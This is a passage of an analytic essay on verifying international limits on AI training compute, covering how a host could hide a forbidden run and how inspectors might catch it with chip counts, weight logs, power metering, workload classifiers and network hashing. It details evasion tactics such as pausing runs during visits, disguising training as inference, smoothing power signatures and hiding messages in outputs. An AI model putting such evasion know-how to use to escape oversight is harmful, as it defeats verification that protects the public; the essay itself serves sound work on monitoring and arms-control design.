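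Moving whole racks avoids most of this, although someone must still disconnect the building's coolant hoses. Lenovo's *Remove a manifold from the rack* allows about ten minutes to drain each of the two main coolant pipes. If every rack needed both drained, that would add 46 hours of work, or just under 5 hours for ten crews. These repair instructions are meant to protect the equipment, and a host in a hurry might skip some steps. NVIDIA asks owners in its *DGX GB200 Service Manual* to contact its support staff for help moving a system, so an orderly move may also leave a record with the manufacturer.

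Inspectors could also look for a sudden drop in electricity use. Lenovo's version of a newer 72-chip rack draws 135 kilowatts, so 139 of them would draw nearly 19 megawatts. If the host switched them all off after hearing of a visit, the drop would appear in the site's power records unless something else took up the load. Missing racks would also leave unused power connections and disconnected coolant hoses, which inspectors could compare with the declared layout. A host that rolled the racks into a back room instead of loading them onto trucks would probably hide more of them in 2 hours. But it could not run them there without a large supply of power and cooling, so inspectors should check what is connected to rooms that the host has declared empty.

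Two hours' notice therefore stops a host from hiding most of a large cluster, but the host can still hide enough chips for a run banned by the draft treaty. Such a run needs about 561,000 chip-hours on Nvidia's older H100 chips at half speed, so a host with 1,400 of them would finish it in 17 days. Newer chips would need less time.

Bringing chips back for a count may take much longer than removing them, depending on what inspectors ask to see. If a chip only has to be in its slot, returning it takes about as long as removing it. If it has to run a short test, someone must first reconnect its power, cooling and network. According to The Stack's *Has Elon Musk's xAI broken a supercomputer deployment record?*, Musk said his AI company xAI took 19 days from receiving the hardware to start training on 100,000 liquid-cooled chips. At that average pace, 10,000 chips would take about 46 hours, longer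 than either notice period.

xAI's 19-day setup was exceptional. *Elon Musk set up 100,000 Nvidia H200 GPUs in 19 days* reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, put the usual time at four years, three of them for planning. A host returning racks to places that already have pipes and cables could perhaps beat xAI's pace. Even so, having the 149 sampled chips run a test would take inspectors little effort and could delay a host that borrows chips by a day or more.

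### Cameras and chips that report their location

Since a host could hide more than a thousand chips even at short notice, inspectors also need evidence from the weeks before an inspection is announced. Scher and Thiergart propose that inspectors count the chips once and then install security cameras, mainly to make sure declared chips don't leave. They think inspectors could start immediately if the host lets them in. A camera at a loading dock would also reveal much less about a company's models than equipment that monitors the chips' computations.

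Dust and power cuts hampered the inspectors' cameras in Iraq. Conditions in a data centre are better, but its operator controls the electricity and the network. In 2025 Baker and colleagues proposed using tamper-evident cameras, which show whether anyone has interfered with them, to watch for people altering the chips. The same cameras could record racks being moved. If the recording stopped shortly before a visit, the host would have to explain the gap.

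Chips could also report their own location. In the version Scher and Thiergart describe, servers around the world send messages to a chip, or to a small processor attached to it, and measure how long the reply takes. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within a thousandth of a second is at most 150 kilometres away. This could show that a chip had left the country, but probably not that it had moved to a warehouse across town. Scher and Thiergart see this imprecision as an advantage, because a host may not want to reveal exactly where its chips are. A chip on a truck would not reply, and inspectors would have a reason to visit if a few hundred chips stopped replying at the same time.

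The method depends on the chip signing each reply with a secret key stored inside it. If the host extracts the key, another device can answer from the declared site while the chip works elsewhere. Baker and colleagues doubt that the security features of current AI chips, or of the next generation, would withstand a determined state. Researchers with small budgets have repeatedly broken the protections of leading companies, and Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 in its own and AMD's secure computing technology. Some products have improved. iPhones, for example, are much harder to break into than ten years ago. But flaws in a chip's hardware usually can't be repaired after manufacture, so a serious one could mean replacing millions of AI chips.

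Inspectors would therefore still have to examine some of the chips in person. Most ways of breaking into a chip leave marks that are very hard to hide, so inspectors could check each sampled chip for physical damage when they read its serial number during the random count.

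## Pausing a training run during a visit: from periodic logs to full accounting, 2023 to 2025

A host that pauses a forbidden training run during an inspection can leave every chip in its rack. The serial numbers will match the declaration, the cameras will film nothing unusual, and checking what the chips are doing that day won't expose the run. The proposals made since 2023 therefore concentrate on what the chips did in the weeks before.

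### Checkpoints and restarts

A checkpoint typically stores the current value of each of a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, along with two running averages per weight that the training algorithm needs to continue. At four bytes per number, that comes to 12 bytes per weight, or about 840 gigabytes for a model with 70 billion weights. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) also gives the 840-gigabyte figure.

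Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) reports measurements from a 2025 run in which a group of companies trained a model with 102 billion weights on 480 chips. Each checkpoint took up about 1.3 terabytes, which would fit on one ordinary drive. For most of the run, the cluster saved a checkpoint every 2.2 hours, which took about 18 seconds. Loading the checkpoint and training data to restart took 33 minutes on average. Each unexpected stop lost an average of 0.98 hours of work, but a host that plans its pause can save first and lose almost none. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that saves after every training step with less than 0.9 percent overhead.

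Developers build these systems because large runs often break down. Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on about 16,000 chips, and *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) counts 466 interruptions in 54 days, or one every 2.8 hours. Meta had planned 47 of them, for firmware upgrades and similar work. Software handled nearly all the restarts, and staff had to do significant manual work only three times. Smaller jobs fail less often. *TrainMover* (2024) reports an average of 7.9 hours between failures for a job on 1,024 chips.

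If inspectors spend three days at a site in every 30, a host that pauses training for the whole of each visit loses a tenth of its running time, so a 90-day run takes 100 days. Reloading adds about half an hour per visit, based on Lablup's average. Shorter notice hardly helps inspectors, because saving the run takes less than a minute.

A stop during a visit is weak evidence of concealment. A run like Llama 3's would have eight or nine interruptions in a 24-hour notice period, and an honest host may halt jobs so that inspectors can open the racks safely. A stop that lasts exactly as long as the visit, month after month, is much harder to explain as chance, but inspectors can only notice that pattern if they have records from the time between visits.

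### Shavit's weight logs

In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit proposed that the chips themselves keep such a record. During training, each chip holds part of the model's weights in its memory. Their exact values depend on the training data, its order, the settings and the random numbers at the start, so a different run would almost never produce the same ones. The scheme uses them as a fingerprint:

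1. At random moments, the chip's firmware (its built-in control software) briefly halts the chip and copies its part of the weights into the host's storage.
2. The firmware computes a hash of the copy, a short code that practically no other data would produce. It stores the hash in memory that only the firmware can write to, or signs it and sends it to a server the inspectors trust.
3. The host keeps a transcript of every run, with the data, the settings and regular checkpoints.
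4. Inspectors later pick chips at random, read the hashes, and ask the host for the transcript that explains each one.
5. They test whether that transcript would really have led to those weights, partly by having a data centre that both sides trust repeat short stretches of the training.

The moments have to be random because a host that knew the schedule could load harmless weights just before each one. To protect trade secrets, the host at first gives inspectors only hashes of its transcripts, and the originals never leave the trusted data centre.

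Pausing a run does little to keep it out of these logs. Shavit assumes that each chip makes an entry once every ten days on average. A chip that spends a full 30 days on a forbidden run then has a 95 percent chance of recording it at least once. If the run stops for a three-day visit, the chance falls only to 93 percent. A run on 10,000 chips would leave about 1,000 entries a day, and inspectors need to find only one.

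Inspectors also don't have to examine every chip. For an owner with 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, Shavit calculates that 771 checks a year, or about 64 a month, would give a 90 percent chance of catching a run of roughly 10^25 operations within a month. A run the size of GPT-3's, about 3 × 10^23 operations, would take 24,300 checks a year. Both figures apply to runs that go on to at least twice the stated size. If the limit is 10^25, a log entry from before the run reached 10^25 doesn't prove a violation, because the host could have stopped the run at that point.

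Checking the transcript is the weakest part of the scheme. A host might forge a transcript that ends in the logged weights, and it might be willing to use more computing power on the forgery than on the run itself. It could also report one long run as several short ones, each supposedly beginning where the last one ended. If the run stops for every inspection, those stops are convenient places to split it. Shavit's remedy is to require every declared run to start from random weights that inspectors can reproduce from a short seed.

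The host could also commit to its data and settings at the start, before it knows what the chips will log. This is hard to apply to reinforcement learning, in which the model generates training data during the run. Other researchers had already defeated earlier tests of this kind, and Shavit left the design of a secure test as an open problem. Inspectors have one advantage because the host must file its transcript without knowing which tests they will run. They can keep some tests secret, as the IAEA does with some of its methods.

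Some owners use AI chips for other work, such as climate modelling, and Shavit knew of no straightforward way for a chip to distinguish this work from training. Until one exists, the scheme has to exempt some chips, and it can verify only the chips that the host lets inspectors monitor. A host might also install the logging firmware just before an inspection, so the chips would have to report earlier that they were running it.

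### From logs to accounting

Weight logs give evidence about particular moments, while compute accounting is meant to cover the whole month. A site with 100,000 chips has 72 million chip-hours in 30 days. If a forbidden run uses 10,000 of those chips and pauses for three days, the host still has to explain 6.48 million chip-hours, or 9 percent of the total.

Under the scheme Scher and Thiergart described in 2024, a site can account for chip-hours by showing what the chips were doing, for example by letting inspectors check a declared job. It can also show that the chips could not have taken part in a large training run, perhaps because they were switched off or had only slow connections to the rest of the site.

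Inspectors then have to decide how many chip-hours each declared job accounts for. This is difficult because the time a chip runs is a poor measure of how much computing it does. Baker and colleagues point out that a chip may perform anywhere from less than 1 percent to around 90 percent of its theoretical maximum number of operations.

Their simplest answer is to assume that the host ran its jobs efficiently:

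chip-hours explained = declared operations ÷ (operations per chip-hour at full speed × highest realistic utilisation)

At 50 percent utilisation, a declared job of 10^24 operations on chips with a peak speed of 10^15 operations a second accounts for about 556,000 chip-hours. If the host says the job took 700,000, the other 144,000 remain unexplained. A host therefore can't hide a second job by claiming that the first one ran slowly. An honest but inefficient operator may also fail the test, and Baker and colleagues suggest giving such operators technical help.

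Inspectors could instead estimate the total number of operations from electricity use, by multiplying the energy the chips used by the number of operations they perform per unit of energy, and compare the result with the declared jobs. But chips often repeat calculations during training, because this takes less memory than storing the results. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a host that declares a run of 10^25 operations when its chips performed 1.5 × 10^25. If inspectors always accepted repetition as the explanation, the host could hide 5 × 10^24 operations. Baker and colleagues would cap how much repetition a host could claim. The strictest cap would allow none, which would make honest training considerably less efficient.

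The remaining method is to compare patterns. A chip-hour would count as explained only if its power use or data traffic matched the pattern expected from the declared job. This would catch some substitutions that checking totals would miss, but a host might find a way to fit the declared job into fewer hours while keeping its pattern.

### What 5 percent leaves over

If the operator of the site with 100,000 chips accounts for 95 percent of its 72 million monthly chip-hours, 3.6 million remain unexplained. If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second in training, which is 40 percent of the speed Shavit uses for an H100, those hours allow about 5 × 10^24 operations a month, or 3 × 10^25 in six months.

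| Chip-hours unexplained | Operations possible in 30 days | Operations possible in six months |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 1.0 × 10^25 | 6.2 × 10^25 |
| 5% | 5.2 × 10^24 | 3.1 × 10^25 |
| 1% | 1.0 × 10^24 | 6.2 × 10^24 |
| 0.1% | 1.0 × 10^23 | 6.2 × 10^23 |

The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. With 5 percent unexplained, the site could pass that figure in 58 days. California's SB 53 sets its threshold for frontier models at 10^26, which the site could reach in about 19 months. Both laws attach duties to such training but don't ban it. The draft treaty's ban begins at 10^24, which the site could reach in six days.

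To rule out a secret run of 10^25 operations over six months, the site would have to explain 98.4 percent of its chip-hours, or 99.8 percent for a run of 10^24. A fixed percentage also becomes more lenient as sites grow, since 5 percent of a million chips allows ten times as much computing as 5 percent of 100,000. An agreement would do better to limit the total number of unexplained operations across months and sites.

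These sums assume the host can combine its spare hours into one run. Five percent could mean 5,000 chips working all month, or the whole site working for 36 hours after the inspectors leave. It could also mean scattered idle minutes on every chip, which would be far less useful to the host because training needs many chips working at the same time. Inspectors should ask when and where the unexplained hours occurred, as well as how many there were.

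### Power records between visits

Baker and colleagues propose measuring chip-hours with electricity meters on the units that supply power to the servers. The meters would take readings at random times, or so often that the host could not practically slow its chips down before each one. Tamper-evident casing and cameras would protect the meters. Inspectors would also look for hidden cables and unmetered generators, and check whether the site's heat and cooling fit the recorded power. They could read the meters on site while the host watched, as the IAEA does with its own devices.

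A large run is easy to see in such records. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports that a data centre's power use can change almost instantly by tens of megawatts when a whole job starts or stops, or when the chips wait for a checkpoint. A host could make the drop smaller by running permitted work instead, but that work would probably have a different pattern of power use.

Storage traffic may reveal even more. In Lablup's cluster, each saved checkpoint caused a brief dip in chip activity and a burst of data to the storage system. Its analysts counted 523 checkpoints in 55 days from those bursts alone. During the main phase of training, they came every 133.5 minutes, with a standard deviation of 5.4 minutes. After a restart, the servers spent about 25 minutes reading data at around 230 gigabytes a second. With similar records, inspectors might see a steady rhythm stop when they announced a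 visit and resume after they left. However, Lablup was studying its own cluster, and nobody there was trying to hide anything. A host could save at other intervals, so the absence of a rhythm would not clear the host.

How much inspectors can prove from power records depends on where the meters are. A few standard meters could cover a whole data centre, but inspectors would have to subtract the power used by cooling and everything else that isn't an AI chip. If they could do this only to within 5 percent, the error would be as large as the hidden run in the example. Measuring each chip separately would be far more precise, but it might require redesigning servers and making and installing millions of sensors. Even then, the energy a chip needs for each operation varies with the kind of calculation, the temperature and the chip's speed setting.

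### Overstated idle time

A host that can't explain some chip-hours as work may say that the chips were idle, which is often plausible. Wan and colleagues report that a three-month run on 9,600 chips spent up to 97 percent of its time on productive training, while Meta reported only that the figure for Llama 3 was more than 90 percent. Suppose a host achieves 97 percent and declares 90. On a site with 100,000 chips, the difference is 5 million chip-hours a month, enough for 7 × 10^24 operations and more than the whole 5 percent allowance. Shared clusters can be idle far more than this. Lablup quotes an earlier analysis of Microsoft's clusters that found a median chip utilisation of about 52 percent. The rest of the accounting would therefore be of little use if inspectors accepted the host's idle time without checking it.

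Inspectors could start with power records. Scher and Thiergart rate a shutdown as easy to verify, and a chip that is switched off draws no power. Idle chips still draw some, so inspectors would need to know how much is normal for that hardware. They could also compare claimed breakdowns with failure records from other facilities. Lablup recorded 23 abnormal stops in 1,294 hours of training, or one every 56 hours. Median recovery time was 1.9 hours when automatic and 3.3 hours when manual, so a host that blamed a three-day stop on a routine failure would need to explain why recovery took so long. Error codes, repair orders and the burst of data reads after a restart should all be consistent with the host's account.

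The host could also overstate its work. It might claim to have run the same job more often than it did, or declare code full of calculations that the chips never performed. Baker and colleagues would look for duplicate jobs, ask for intermediate results, and inspect the code for calculations that serve no purpose, which they expect to be the hardest to catch.

Meters sometimes break down, so a missing week of readings could result from a fault or from concealment. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft, warns that cheating becomes less risky if the host can pass off every anomaly as a malfunction. But if inspectors treat every malfunction as cheating, the agreement will soon collapse. The draft proposes testing the equipment beforehand to learn how it normally fails, and agreeing on steps for investigating a discrepancy until both sides know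 the cause.

### What inspectors could use now

A host could start keeping a register of its jobs, with full training transcripts, almost immediately. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that this would take less than a year to set up. Storage would be a real cost, since the files in Lablup's cluster, mostly checkpoints, grew by about 510 terabytes in 55 days. Cameras and ordinary site-wide electricity meters are also available. Neither can establish what the chips computed, but a meter could show that a site was running at full power on days when the host had declared most of it idle.

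Checking the register is harder. Scher and Thiergart expected trusted data centres, which would repeat parts of declared jobs, to take one to five years. They expected compute accounting itself to take less than a year but rated its feasibility as only medium, and it would be weak without some way to verify the jobs. Inspectors could instead read the code running on the chips. This needs no new technology, but a host would probably resist because it would reveal some of the most valuable secrets a company or government has.

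Interviews also need little preparation. Someone has to stop the run before each visit and restart it afterwards, and the engineers working on it will notice that it repeatedly stops for three days. Baker and colleagues list AI engineers and cluster management staff among those likely to know about undeclared work, but caution that a host could confine the secret to a small, loyal group.

Weight logs, like location reports, depend on chip security that a determined state could probably break. Separate sensors avoid some of that problem because engineers can add them to existing servers. The sensors still need tamper-proof enclosures, and researchers need better models of how much power each kind of job should use.

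The *System overview* draft also proposes adding devices to existing hardware, ideally for less than 1 percent of the hardware's cost. The devices would continuously record the site's network traffic and send inspectors only hashes of it, while the host stored the data. Inspectors could later demand a random sample of the data and check it against the hashes. Pausing the training run for a visit would not change the hashes already sent.

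## Declaring training as inference, 2024 to 2026

A host that keeps a forbidden training run going through an inspection has to account for the chip-hours in its job register, and the obvious choice is to declare them as inference. Large AI companies answer requests day and night, so 10,000 chips running inference would surprise nobody. The chip count and total hours will both be right, so inspectors have to work out whether the job really is inference.

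### How training and inference differ

Training repeats the same step many times. The model processes a batch of examples (the forward pass), the chips calculate how each weight should change to reduce the errors (the backward pass), and then they change the weights (the update). Inference needs only the forward pass.

When thousands of chips train one model, groups of them work on different examples and must combine their proposed changes to the model, called gradients, before each update. For a model with 70 billion weights, at two bytes per number, each group has about 140 gigabytes of gradients to share at every step. A group that answers text requests receives prompts and sends replies, at a few bytes per word. Chips within a group exchange a lot of data during both training and inference, because a large model doesn't fit on one chip.

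Training also takes more memory than inference. During training, the chips hold the weights, the gradients, the running averages that go into a checkpoint, and intermediate results from the forward pass. Inference needs only the weights and a working record of each conversation. But a busy inference server may fill the rest of its memory with these records, so memory use is weak evidence of training.

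Power use is easier to measure from outside. In a large training run, the chips all calculate at once and then draw less power while they exchange gradients. This cycle repeats about once a second, as Kimpson, Baker and Graham explain in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026). Inference servers constantly add and drop requests, so their power use varies irregularly.

Reinforcement learning has narrowed all of these differences. The model writes many attempts at a problem, a program or another model scores them, and an update makes high-scoring answers more likely. Much of the computation goes into writing the attempts, which is inference, and separate chips can do the updates. The inference chips run only forward passes, exchange mostly text with the rest of the site, and need new weights from time to time. A host could therefore declare a large part of such a run as inference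 and describe those chips accurately, because they are part of a training run only in that the text they generate is later used to update the model.

An agreement could deal with some of this by restricting which models a site may run. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification*, describes two kinds of check. Inference-only verification would establish that monitored chips run only inference from permitted models. Training verification would allow some training within agreed limits, which is probably harder to check. Lui warns against putting most of the field's effort into inference-only checks, but they have one advantage against disguised reinforcement learning, because every update produces a model that is not on the permitted list. Using monitored chips to generate text with the new weights therefore breaks the rule, whatever the host does with the text.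 To enforce this, inspectors must be able to tell two nearly identical models apart.

### Classifying jobs by power use

In 2024 Scher and Thiergart doubted that inspectors could classify jobs from power use and similar outside measurements if the host was a well-resourced state. They thought it might become feasible if the host gave inspectors temporary access to its code. Inspectors could then measure known jobs on the site's own chips and learn what each permitted job looks like. Without that access, they would have to learn from jobs on their own hardware and hope that the host's chips behave the same way. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which published their report, repeated in its March 2026 *Summary* that indirect methods are hard to defend against cheating.

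In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) tested whether a classifier could detect training disguised as inference. It used readings that chips report about themselves, such as power and memory use, from nine models of chip. Over five rounds, the classifier faced an operator who was trying to hide training. It was right 98.2 percent of the time on average across twenty kinds of disguise, each of which they left out of its training data before testing it. It caught only 43 percent in the hardest case, where the operator had access to an earlier version of the classifier and mixed real inference with a light form of fine-tuning that changes only a small fraction of the model's parameters.

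These rates hold only if the readings are genuine, and the host can currently falsify them because its own software collects them. It could replay readings from a permitted job while the chips ran a different one.

Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, avoided this problem by clamping a current probe around the power cables of an Nvidia H200 chip. In an inspection, the probe would belong to the inspectors. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 openly available language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their detector distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy, even for language models it had not trained on. The update phase was the easiest to recognise because the chip mostly moves data in and out of memory and its power use briefly drops.

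Gargiulo and Kulp then tried four disguises in another 680 recordings. For three of them, a detector trained on the other disguises caught at least 99 percent of the training. For the fourth, light fine-tuning mixed with inference, it caught between 48 and 88 percent, depending on the model. They then added a rule to detect the brief drop in power at each update, and detection rose to at least 98 percent. They wrote this rule for a disguise they already knew, so the higher figure is a poor guide to how well the detector would work against a new one.

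The disguises also reduced training speed by 28 to 69 percent, so a run that would normally take 90 days would take between 125 and 293. A host racing a rival might find that too slow, but one that only wanted to evade a ban might accept it.

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested an approach closer to the one Scher and Thiergart had suggested. His monitor learned only from recordings of declared work on the chip it monitored, with no examples of training, and raised an alarm whenever the chip did anything else. In 23.4 hours of recordings, it flagged at least 99.9 percent of the five-second windows that contained training, including training disguised in five ways. On the main test day, it caught all 188 stretches of training hidden among inference, with a median delay of three seconds.

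It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. This is a good result for one chip, but at the same rate a site with 10,000 monitored chips would produce about 27,000 false alarms a day. The rate for a busy site could be quite different, because the chip was idle for most of those hours and generated text for only 29 minutes.

The recordings of declared work are the weak point, because the host controls the chip while inspectors record it. Kimpson used one set of recordings to teach the monitor what declared work looks like and another to set the alarm threshold. When he added a minute and a half of recorded AI training to the 28 minutes of recordings used to set the threshold, the monitor completely missed one of the disguised runs. The monitor also raised fewer alarms on honest work, so nothing else looked wrong.

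An honest mistake can have the same effect. In one test, the teaching set contained only text generation, while the threshold set also included idle time. The monitor treated idle time as very unusual but acceptable, so it also accepted training and missed all 188 stretches of it.

To guard against this, inspectors would have to watch the host's chips closely enough during the recordings to be sure that nobody was training. They would also need recordings from several days, because a monitor that learned from a few minutes on one day flagged 29 percent of the same kind of text generation on other days. They should also sometimes run training on purpose to see whether the alarm goes off. Kimpson recommends making these tests closely resemble declared work, because a monitor that can no longer detect disguised training may still detect ordinary training.

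He also ran Gargiulo and Kulp's published detectors on his own recordings. The detector they had trained to resist disguises caught all three runs in which training shared the chip with inference, but it also labelled every window of genuine prompt-reading, the first stage of answering a request, as training. Their simpler detector made that mistake in only 2.4 percent of windows but missed one of the three hidden runs entirely. A detector that is accurate on one set of recordings may therefore be inaccurate on another, which supports Scher and Thiergart's case for measuring known jobs at the site.

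None of these experiments comes close to a test against a state. Kimpson's disguises did not adapt to his monitor, and he left out the light fine-tuning that had caused the most trouble in the two earlier studies. His model had 168 million weights, far fewer than a frontier model, and ran on a single chip. Both probe experiments used an H200 hosted by Amodo Design, a company in Sheffield. Its head, Tom Milton, wants the British government to support this kind of work. In *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification*, he declares his commercial interest. Kimpson and Gargiulo have published their recordings, so others can check the results.

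Putting a probe on every chip would take a lot of equipment. In October 2026, Kimpson and colleagues used simulated data to test a cheaper arrangement, a single meter on a site's power supply. Their method looks for the once-a-second rhythm of training and tracks it as it speeds up or slows down. When the operator did not try to hide the training, the method detected at least 96 percent of runs from five minutes of readings, with a 1 percent false-alarm rate. The meter needs to take only two readings a second.

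Of eight simulated ways to hide training, only one worked, varying the amount of work in each step to an extreme degree. In its strongest form, this hid training in up to 73 percent of five-minute observations, but over a whole day inspectors would still catch at least 87 percent of such runs. In small-scale training experiments, the same method required 93 to 267 percent more computation to get equally good results.

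This method works only if the rhythm in power use reaches the meter. Data centres already have reasons to smooth their power use, and a large enough battery between the chips and the meter would remove the rhythm. Loads other than training can have a similar rhythm and cause false alarms. The text-generation stage of reinforcement learning would probably have no such rhythm, so a site that did only that stage would look like an ordinary inference site.

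### Limiting the data between groups of chips

Inspectors could also make large training runs impractical by restricting the network. Scher and Thiergart give the example of groups of 128 chips with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to everything else. The slow connections would carry enough data for prompts and replies but not for gradients. Scher and Thiergart consider this one of the most promising options, partly because it needs only minor changes to existing technology and no access to the host's code.

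Suppose, using invented figures, that a group of 128 chips produces 100,000 words a second at 4 bytes each, or 0.4 megabytes a second. An outside connection that carries 10 megabytes a second would have 25 times the capacity needed for that text. But sending 140 gigabytes of gradients over it once would take nearly four hours, and ordinary training does this at every step.

The limit depends on physical control of the network. Inspectors have to check the cables and switches and make sure nobody adds a faster link after they leave. An honest host also needs to load new models, which are as large as the gradients, so inspectors would have to supervise a faster connection for that purpose. Images and video need more capacity than text, so a site that served them would need a looser limit.

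A group of chips can still train a model by itself. At 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second per chip, 128 H100 chips would take about 226 days to reach 10^24 operations, where the draft treaty's ban begins, and more than six years to reach 10^25. Newer chips are faster, so an agreement would have to shrink the groups as hardware improved.

Developers are also learning to train with less communication, mainly to spread runs across several sites, and the same techniques would weaken this limit. Even without them, the limit would hinder reinforcement learning less than ordinary training, because groups that write attempts send out mostly text and can work for a while with slightly old weights. The limit therefore works best against the kind of training that was dominant when Scher and Thiergart proposed it.

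A more drastic option is to build chips that can do only inference. Several companies already sell chips specialised for inference, and MIRI expects these to be inefficient for large-scale training. But MIRI thinks a determined state might train on them anyway, so an agreement would need chips designed to prevent training.

### Re-running declared jobs

The most direct way to check a declared job is to repeat part of it on a computing cluster that both sides trust, as Shavit proposed for training runs. This is easier for inference in one respect, because a reply depends only on the model, the prompt and a few settings. The cluster can therefore repeat one reply without repeating everything that came before it.

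The host has to commit to its records before it knows which ones inspectors will choose. *SciCheck* (2026), a scheme for checking whether scientists carried out the training they report, includes a procedure for this. The scientist divides the run into segments, saves the weights at the beginning and end of each, and publishes a hash that covers them all. Random numbers generated after the hash is published determine which segments the verifier repeats.

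As in a chip count, the sample can be small. If 1 percent of a host's declared replies are false, 300 random checks have a 95 percent chance of including at least one false reply. The checks help only if false replies reliably fail them, which is harder to ensure than it sounds.

Even when a host is honest, two runs of the same model may give slightly different results. Chips add long lists of numbers in parallel and round as they go, so the total depends slightly on the order of addition. Occasionally the difference changes a word in the output. A host could blame a suspicious mismatch on rounding. It could also use this variation to hide messages in its replies, a method Rinberg and colleagues described in 2025.

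*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) shows that rounding differences between chips are predictable. Its software simulates how each kind of chip rounds, and it predicted the exact output of language models on four Nvidia chips, the L40, L40S, A100 and H100. If inspectors could do this routinely, a host could no longer blame rounding when outputs didn't match. Inspectors could also look for the small differences between a permitted model and one changed by a few updates. The result shows how well inspectors can reproduce declared work, but measuring how often they would catch a host that made false declarations would require an experiment against a cheating operator.

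A cryptographic proof might make repetition unnecessary. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduces FlashProve, a system in which a provider commits to a model and then proves that this model produced each reply. Anthropic suggests that such proofs could help verify limits on the pace of AI development. Earlier work of this kind gives reason for caution, as Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, cite a finding that a "hollow" model could pass an older type of inference proof with little compute.

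Re-running and proofs both establish that declared work took place, but the chips may also have done other work. Inspectors therefore need compute accounting too, and the same paper by Kimpson and colleagues measures how much an electricity meter can help. The host controls much of what determines a chip's energy use per operation, including the chip's voltage and the format in which it stores numbers. The host could run its declared job with as little energy as possible, let inspectors assume that the job needed more, and use the difference for hidden work.

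In the worst case on Nvidia A100 chips, energy readings alone could not rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the machine's capacity over the whole period. The figure can exceed 100% because hidden work may use a faster number format than declared work. A real host might not be able to reach this upper limit, but one schedule found in the study hid at least 41% of capacity.

The limit fell to 0.059 if inspectors could re-run the declared work under the conditions they had observed and the host accepted every other restriction in the study. If the same fraction applied to 100,000 H100 chips, a host could hide about 1.5 × 10^25 operations a month, fifteen times the threshold for the draft treaty's ban.

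The host has to be sure that the trusted cluster won't leak the host's models, and inspectors have to be sure that the host hasn't tampered with it. Baker and colleagues suggest building small clusters that both sides can guard. They also say that detecting code and data that a host has designed to pass a partial re-run is an unsolved problem.

Re-running would not expose reinforcement learning in which a permitted model writes all the text. Every sampled reply would match, because the model did write it. The forbidden training would use this text later, on other chips and perhaps at another site.

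### Recording network traffic

Inspectors could look for that kind of transfer by recording what the chips send and receive. Baker and colleagues propose devices that intercept data between chips, where gradients would be directly visible. Some versions could fit existing hardware, but the strongest would require new equipment next to the chips. Nobody has yet worked out how to show from such traffic that a cluster ran only the job its owner claimed.

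*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, by Naci Cankaya and four colleagues, puts the recording devices on the cables between the cluster and the outside world, where optical splitters copy the signal. Inspectors would receive only hashes of the traffic. In the related working draft, *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, Cankaya describes how inspectors would use the hashes:

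1. The host provides a list that says what each stretch of traffic contained, such as the reply to a particular request.
2. The host enters the stretches that inspectors pick into a sealed facility with no outside connection.
3. Computers in the facility check the data and re-run the declared jobs if necessary.
4. The facility tells inspectors only whether the jobs complied, in a format that both sides agreed on beforehand.

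If the host switched a recording device off, inspectors would notice the missing hashes. The host would instead have to make the device send false hashes and produce matching data whenever inspectors asked. Cankaya assumes that hosts want to stay hidden, so inspectors need to catch them only once.

Devices on the outside cables are meant to stop the host from getting the results of a training run out of the cluster. They would not record a run that took place entirely inside it. They work only if they cover every cable, and inspectors would also need guards at the doors and sensors to detect radio or sound signals. Even then, a host could hide information in the timing of its messages or in the technical labels attached to them. Cankaya and colleagues have designed a gateway device to remove such hidden signals. They expect a small team of engineers could build a demonstration version in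 a few months.

Inspectors could also wipe the chips' memory at intervals, so that a hidden run would lose its progress. In a first test, however, Amodo needed about 24 hours to wipe a rack in a way that inspectors could verify, and apparently left more than 100 terabytes untouched.

That is far from what would be needed, according to the blog post *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*. Its author would be confident that checks on inference could slow training substantially if they met at least one of three conditions:

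- The chips prove what they are doing for more than 95 percent of their computation.
- Inspectors wipe the chips' memory every few minutes.
- Re-running replies leaves less than 0.01 percent of the output's capacity for hidden messages.

The author knew of no prototype that reached any of these levels. Predicting rounding exactly should help with the last level, because it removes one of the places where a host could hide a message.

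The designs are also changing quickly. Cankaya later called the working draft outdated because cryptographic proofs had come closer to practical use than expected, which could remove the need for a sealed facility. Cankaya also thinks there may be less intrusive ways to collect evidence than tapping the network. But *Recent work on AI workload verification* (2026) concluded on 1 December that this equipment is not ready to install. It was written by a blogger who signs as David (in Somerville) and does not claim to be an expert. He expects that a treaty to pause training now would probably mean shutting data centres down, then using inspections and satellite images to check that they stayed shut. Working tools of the kind described here would allow the data centres to reopen for inference.

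## Shifting the work to affiliated sites, 2024 to 2026

Checks on power, traffic and declared jobs cover only the sites where inspectors apply them. If a host runs forbidden training elsewhere, it can show inspectors everything at the declared site, where every chip will be in its rack and the job register will be accurate.

Shifting work to an affiliated site is much faster than trucking racks away, because the hardware stays in place. At 12 bytes per weight, a checkpoint for a model with 100 billion weights is about 1.2 terabytes, which a connection of 10 gigabits a second could carry in 16 minutes. The host also needs free chips at the affiliated site, and those are harder to arrange at short notice. If 10,000 newer chips start training there, the site's power use rises by nearly 19 megawatts, unless the chips were already busy, in which case their previous work has to stop or move elsewhere.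 A host that kept the project away from the declared site from the start does not need to transfer anything.

### Where the work can go

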